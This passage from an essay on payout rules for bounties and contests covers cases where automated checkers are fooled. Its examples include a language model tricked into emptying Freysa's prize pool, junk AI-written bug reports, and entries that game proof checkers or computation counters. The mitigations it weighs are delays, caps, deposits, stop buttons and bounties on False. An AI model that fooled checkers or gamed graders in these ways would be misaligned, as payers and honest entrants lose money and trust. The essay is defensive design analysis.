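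Another reply suggested using smart contracts to restrict what a model may do. That would stop a deceived model from emptying unrelated accounts, but it wouldn't have saved Freysa's pool, because the model had to be able to pay a winner.

A language model is less dangerous when its answer is only a proposal. In mid-2025 UMA introduced the Optimistic Truth Bot, which uses language models to answer market questions. If somebody proposes a bad answer from the bot, anyone can dispute it before the payout, though this helps only if somebody is checking proposals.

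### When reports cost nothing to send

Expert reviewers can spot false claims that would fool a model, but each review takes time. Before curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026, the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, tried milder ways to stop worthless AI-written reports. According to LWN, a form asking whether the sender had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

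Refusing all AI-assisted reports would also have been a mistake. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections. But reviewers couldn't tell the good reports from the rest without reading them all.

The senders' arithmetic explains the flood. Suppose a report costs s to produce, wins a prize R with probability a, and requires a deposit D that the sender loses if reviewers reject it. Sending it pays when

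aR > s + (1 − a)D.

In an invented example, the prize is $500, each report costs the sender ten cents, and no deposit is required. The sender breaks even if one report in 5,000 succeeds. Those 5,000 reports cost the sender $500, but reviewing them costs the payer $250,000 if each takes an hour at $50 an hour.

A $10 deposit raises the break-even success rate to about 2%, and a $50 deposit, enough to cover the review, raises it to about 9%. With the larger deposit, a researcher whose reports are right half the time would lose an average of $25 per report in deposits and win an average of $250. Most professionals could afford that, but it could put off a student with a first discovery. Honest researchers would also lose their deposit whenever a reviewer wrongly rejected their report.

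The harm done by a flood of entries depends on what happens to the ones nobody reads. In a bug bounty, genuine reports wait in the queue while the flaws they describe stay unfixed. Bugcrowd's queue more than quadrupled in three weeks. In an optimistic oracle, an unread answer becomes the official one. Someone who overwhelms the people watching for errors could therefore get a false answer accepted without persuading anybody, and would risk only the bonds.

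Limits based on reputation work better than bans because a banned user can open a new account, but that account starts without a record. According to its documentation, UMA requires proposers to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%. Newcomers can build this record on markets that are open to everyone. UMA also removes proposers who front-run others, because front-running would let them build a good record by copying other people's proposals.

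Accuracy on easy questions may not predict accuracy on hard ones. Polymarket Guide quotes a complaint that most of the approved addresses are bots. A bot can earn a 95% accuracy record by reporting football scores, but that doesn't show it can distinguish an interim agreement from a permanent peace.

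## Which payout rules limit the loss when the checker is wrong?

Most of the checkers described so far have accepted something they shouldn't have, so a payer should plan for a flaw that nobody has found yet. The payout rule can limit the loss by holding the money while people examine the entry, keeping most of the money out of reach, or rewarding people who report a flaw instead of using it.

### A week's delay and a way to stop

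In Fomin's thread in November 2024, Bolton Bailey outlined a failsafe for theorem bounties. The contract would hold every payout for about a week. If anybody proved False, control of the funds would pass to a multisig, an account that can spend only when several key holders sign. Bailey hoped that well-meaning experts would study a faulty proof in time to trigger the failsafe. The two-sentence proposal doesn't say who would hold the keys.

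If the checker accepts a proof of False, it must have a flaw, and nobody has to persuade a judge of that. An attacker would submit "proofs" of ordinary theorems, because those carry the bounties, but an expert who understands the trick behind them can turn it into a proof of False that the checker accepts.

A one-week delay before payout would have been long enough to catch the Collatz "disproof", which Kiran Gopinathan reduced to a proof of False in three days, but not BestPetting's hidden answers, which took nine months to surface. An alarm that detects contradictions would also miss a correct proof of a misstated theorem, because that proof contains none.

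Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, uses a similar delay with real money. Before users can withdraw funds to Ethereum, somebody has to propose a summary of Optimism's ledger. Anyone who disagrees can challenge it in a "dispute game", in which both sides put down bonds and a program decides the winner. If the program gets it wrong, an official called the Guardian can pause withdrawals, cancel individual games, or switch to a fallback in which only approved parties may propose and challenge, according to Optimism's *Fault proofs security*. The bonds stay locked for seven days to allow time for this. Another waiting period, described in Base's *Bridge integration*, gives the Guardian time to cancel a decided game before anyone can complete a withdrawal that relies on it.

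The Optimism Foundation switched to the fallback in August 2024 while developers prepared fixes for flaws in the dispute system. Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10* reports that auditors had found these flaws, including one that let an attacker defeat a correct proposal. Nobody had exploited them. The switch cancelled pending withdrawals, so an honest user who had started one six days before the upgrade would wait 13 days in total.

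When the checker is wrong, the loss stays limited only if the mechanism for stopping payouts works. Optimism's *The Fault Proof System is available for the OP Stack* describes a bug hunt that, for this reason, focused on the safety nets and overrides.

### Does a stop button bring back the trusted party?

Fomin chose a blockchain so that solvers wouldn't have to trust the payer. If somebody can cancel a payout, solvers depend on that person's honesty again. A payer with that power could read a valid proof, learn from it and refuse to pay. A commenter on Mofi's proposal similarly worried that if flaws are common and Optimism is often in its fallback, the network's safety depends mostly on the people in charge, which defeats the purpose of the dispute system.

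Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, treat this as a cost to weigh against the others. For a single type of attack, their model is

expected cost = cost of the power existing + chance of an attack × (time to stop it × damage per hour + disruption).

The payer bears the first cost even if nobody ever presses the button, because users trust the system less.

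In 52 real interventions, small fixed groups of key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, appointed committees took 60–90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. The key holders' average containment success was 38%, compared with 54% for committees, though there were only nine committee cases and the attacks differed.

Half an hour is too slow to stop a flash-loan theft, which is over in one transaction. But with a one-week payout delay, no money leaves until the week ends, so a bounty payer can give the stop button to a larger and slower group than a lender can.

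Defenders of stop buttons have three main replies to the objection. One is to keep the power narrow. According to Elem and Talmon, the emergency committee of the exchange Curve can stop new token rewards but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. They found that narrow interventions contained attacks about as well as broad ones. A bounty committee could have the power to postpone a payout but not redirect it. Bailey's key holders would have more power, since they would control the whole pot, but only after the checker had accepted a proof of False.

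Another response is to make the power to pause expire. Balancer, a decentralised exchange, did this with its older pools. When attackers took more than $120 million in November 2025, Balancer said that many of the affected pools "were outside the pause window", according to FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025). Elem and Talmon report that the team could still pause a newer version, which contained the loss there. A time limit that starts when the contract launches protects users from its operators, but it is safe only if all the serious flaws turn up early. For a bounty, the limit can start with each claim instead, so that the committee has a week to object to any claim, however old the contract is.

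The last response is to divide the power among independent people. In April 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, froze 30,766 ether stolen from Kelp DAO. The frozen ether was worth about $71.1 million, out of a theft of $292 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Releasing it requires a separate decision by Arbitrum's governance. But the council froze it by temporarily replacing one of the network's core contracts, as Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that the freeze fuelled the debate over decentralisation. The council could use the same power against any user, so users have to rely on its restraint.

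### Capping the money behind one checker

A payout cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the attack. This matters because a few very large thefts cause most of the damage. Elem and Talmon attribute about 80% of the losses in 601 exploits to fewer than 50 of them.

The hypothetical foundation from earlier uses one checker for 200 bounties of $500 each, so B is $100,000. Finding a flaw costs c, and the attacker faces no penalty, so F is zero. The foundation could cap total payouts at $10,000, delay payouts so that reviewers stop half of all attacks (d = 0.5), or do both. The table shows the attacker's expected profit.

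| Payout rule | Flaw costs $20,000 | Flaw costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 available at once | $80,000 | $98,000 |
| $100,000 with the delay | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| $10,000 cap, no delay | −$10,000 | $8,000 |
| $10,000 cap with the delay | −$15,000 | $3,000 |

The cap does more than the delay, but if AI makes flaws cheap to find, even both together leave the attacker a small profit.

The rows with a delay assume that reviewers catch all of an attacker's claims or none of them. Suppose instead that they catch each false claim independently, with a probability of one half. If a catch cancels only that claim, the attacker still collects about $50,000. If a single catch freezes the whole pot, an attacker who files all 200 claims at once will almost certainly get nothing, and one who files them one at a time will collect only $500 on average before the first catch. Real attackers would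 probably collect more, because reviewers who miss a trick once may miss it again. Still, freezing the whole pot when reviewers catch the first false claim saves the payer a lot, though it makes honest claimants wait.

The cap has drawbacks for honest solvers. The foundation could offer only 20 of its bounties at a time, and it couldn't offer a $50,000 prize for a hard theorem. It could instead keep the full $100,000 in the pot and release at most $10,000 a week, but then solvers who finished all 200 problems would wait up to ten weeks for their money. A weekly limit also only limits the loss if somebody notices the attack. Otherwise the attacker could come back every week until the pot was empty.

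A cap on each contract doesn't limit the total loss if many contracts use the same checker. An attacker who can fool the checker can take $10,000 from each of ten payers, which adds up to as much as a single $100,000 contract with no cap.

### A bounty on False

A bounty for a proof of False is a standing reward for reporting a flaw in the checker, and the checker can trigger the payout automatically. When Kim Morrison asked for one, Fomin posted it within 20 minutes. Hirai had paid out on one ten years earlier.

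To compete with theft, the reward has to exceed what someone who has already found a flaw could expect to steal. In the example, that means more than $100,000 with no other protection, $50,000 with the delay, $10,000 with the cap and $5,000 with both. The foundation could afford a reward just over $5,000 but hardly one over $100,000.

The contract must also stop somebody who can prove False from claiming the ordinary bounties first and the reward for the proof afterwards. An accepted proof of False should therefore cancel all pending claims and freeze the rest of the pot, so that the finder has to choose between the bounties and the reward.

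This rule also gives other people a reason to check. Anyone who reads a pending claim and turns its trick into a proof of False can collect the reward, provided that commit and reveal stops others from copying that proof. The rule doesn't remove the verifier's dilemma, because people who check earn nothing in weeks when every claim is honest.

Payers who use other kinds of checker can choose a different impossible result. For a zero-knowledge verifier, it might be a certificate for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. In a contest for fast programs, it might be a running time below the physical minimum. Such a bounty reveals only flaws that lead to the chosen result, so it doesn't reveal badly worded tasks.

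In Fomin's thread, Morrison also worried that people might hear that a bounty site's checker had accepted a proof of False and conclude that Lean itself was broken. Fomin promised not to present it that way, but Kevin Buzzard replied that the media might.

### Are flaw bounties large enough to compete with theft?

Most known examples fall far short. Cork's top reward was less than 1% of what its attacker took. Rekt News reports that the lender Euler Finance had a $1 million bounty programme before it lost $197 million in 2023, so the bounty was about 0.5% of the loss. Euler has since raised the bounty to $7.5 million. Companies have offered more after a theft. The attacker who took about $42 million from the exchange GMX in 2025 kept $5 million of it, or 12%, as a reward for returning the rest.

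A few programmes offer rewards large enough that they might persuade a would-be thief to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Wormhole, a service for moving coins between blockchains, paid $10 million for a single report in 2022, and LayerZero launched a $15 million programme in 2023. These examples show that some people report the valuable flaws they find, but not that they would have stolen the money if the reward had been smaller.

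Rekt News also cites the platform Immunefi, which has paid more than $120 million in bounties and counts over $25 billion in user funds as protected, a ratio of about half a cent per dollar. This ratio is weak evidence about how much the reward matters to finders, because "protected" may include money that no thief could have reached. If every reported flaw could have released the funds counted against it, most finders accepted far less than they could have stolen, which would suggest that conscience, law and the difficulty of keeping stolen money matter more than the reward.

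A large reward doesn't ensure that anyone looks for flaws. Foom's bounty of about $500,000 stood for eight months while anyone could see the flaw in Foom's verifier. There is almost no evidence about the price of a flaw in a proof checker. Jason Rute guessed in January 2026 that a flaw in a combination of Lean checkers might be worth at least $1,000 to its finder, but TheoremMarketplace had no real money to test that guess.

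### Deposits that honest solvers can lose

A deposit adds to F, but a solver forfeits it only if somebody rejects the entry. If a false entry fools the checker, the solver gets the deposit back along with the prize. To deter an attacker, the deposit has to stay locked throughout the delay, as Optimism's bonds do. Cancelling a dispute game on Optimism also seizes the attacker's bonds. OP Labs, where Mofi works, therefore proposed publishing flaws immediately if they were costly to exploit, and switching to the fallback before publishing flaws that were cheap to exploit.

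In the example with both the cap and the delay, an attacker whose flaw cost $2,000 to obtain still expects a $3,000 profit from 20 false claims. Removing that profit would take $6,000 in deposits, so each solver would have to risk $300 to win $500. Better reviewing would burden honest solvers less. If reviewers stopped 80% of attacks instead of 50%, the profit would disappear without any deposits.

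Deposits also make the checker's other mistakes more expensive. Optimism acknowledges that if a dispute game reaches the wrong result, honest challengers lose their bonds unless the Guardian steps in. One of the flaws auditors found in 2024 could have cost honest challengers their bonds even when the game reached the right result.

### Publishing entries and paying in stages

Publishing the winning entries lets people outside the contest look for tricks. ARC Prize, which offers $2 million in 2026 for progress on reasoning tests for AI, requires entrants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so a cheat has to expose a trick before knowing whether it worked. In the unrelated ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, contestants predict the behaviour of neural networks using a fixed amount of computation. A winner who won't release the code forfeits the prize to the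 next team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

Publication lets rivals copy a solver's ideas, so some solvers will try to comply without revealing much. Bailey pointed out that a solver could make a proof too convoluted for anyone to learn from. A proof like that could also hide an exploit.

ARC Prize limits part of its loss by paying in stages. In its contest for agents that explore unfamiliar environments, it set aside $75,000 for the leading entrants who had published by 30 June or 30 September, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. If June's leaders had exploited a flaw, the organisers would have lost at most $37,500 before outsiders could read the code. But $700,000 of the $850,000 total goes to the first eligible agent with a perfect score, which a broken checker is likely to award.

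Stages also give organisers a chance to repair the checker. The White-Box challenge had $50,000 in prizes for its first phase and $100,000 for its second. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, contestants in the first phase could do calculations outside the tool that counts computation, and these were counted by how long they took. The second phase banned this, so contestants whose programs depended on outside libraries had to rewrite them. It also cut the daily limit from 50 submissions to 10.

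The same notice asks contestants to report any operation that the tool prices wrongly instead of exploiting it. These reports can count towards awards, typically of $500 to $5,000. The awards are small compared with the main prizes, but winners have to provide photo ID and proof of address, so someone who cheats has more to lose than an anonymous attacker.

A bounty for a single theorem has no second phase, but the payer could still hold back part of the prize for some months. An honest solver would then have to wait for that part.

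### What contest organisers reserve the right to do

Contests that pay by bank transfer or ship a prize usually have a person review the verdict before payment. The terms of NVIDIA's 2025 contest for fast GPU programs can be compared with Kaggle's general rules. HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* reproduces those rules for a $100,000 contest sponsored by a trading firm.

| | NVIDIA | Kaggle |
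|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the winner | NVIDIA's judges, at their sole discretion | The private leaderboard, if the entry follows the rules |
| Grounds for disqualification | Breaking the rules, or involvement in fraud, bugs or tampering that NVIDIA thinks have corrupted the contest | Breaking the rules, or a reasonable belief that the entrant cheated |
| Chance to correct a problem | Only for faulty paperwork | The sponsor may allow a week |
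| What the winner supplies | A signed release and any other documents requested | Code that reproduces the winning entry, a licence to use it, and signed forms |
| Time to deliver the prize after the paperwork | Up to 60 days | About 30 days |
| Final decision | NVIDIA's judges | The sponsor |

Kaggle's rules constrain the sponsor more, because the scores set the ranking and the sponsor needs a reason to depart from it. NVIDIA's terms make it easier to reject a trick that nobody foresaw, such as the entry that combined 15 timed calls into one, but entrants have to trust the judges more. AIcrowd tries to cover unforeseen tricks with a rule that lists banned ways of avoiding the computation counter and then bans "any other mechanism having that effect".

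Review works only if it finishes before the prize is paid. GPU MODE analysed the 15-call entry in March 2026, when NVIDIA, under its terms, may still have been holding the prizes. Kaggle's deadlines add up to about seven weeks, which would not have been long enough to catch BestPetting.

A final review also takes far less work than reviewing everything, because people need to examine only the entries in line for money. AIcrowd runs automated checks on every submission, sends some of the flagged ones to an AI-assisted review, and leaves unresolved cases to a person. Reviews continue after scoring, so a high leaderboard rank doesn't mean an entry has passed.

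Honest entrants bear the risk that a reviewer is wrong or unfair. Neither NVIDIA's terms nor Kaggle's rules provide for an independent appeal. To challenge a decision, an entrant would have to sue, in Santa Clara for NVIDIA's contest or in Amsterdam for the trading firm's. A lawsuit would cost much more than the first prize in each round of NVIDIA's contest, a computer and a conference pass together worth about $5,200.
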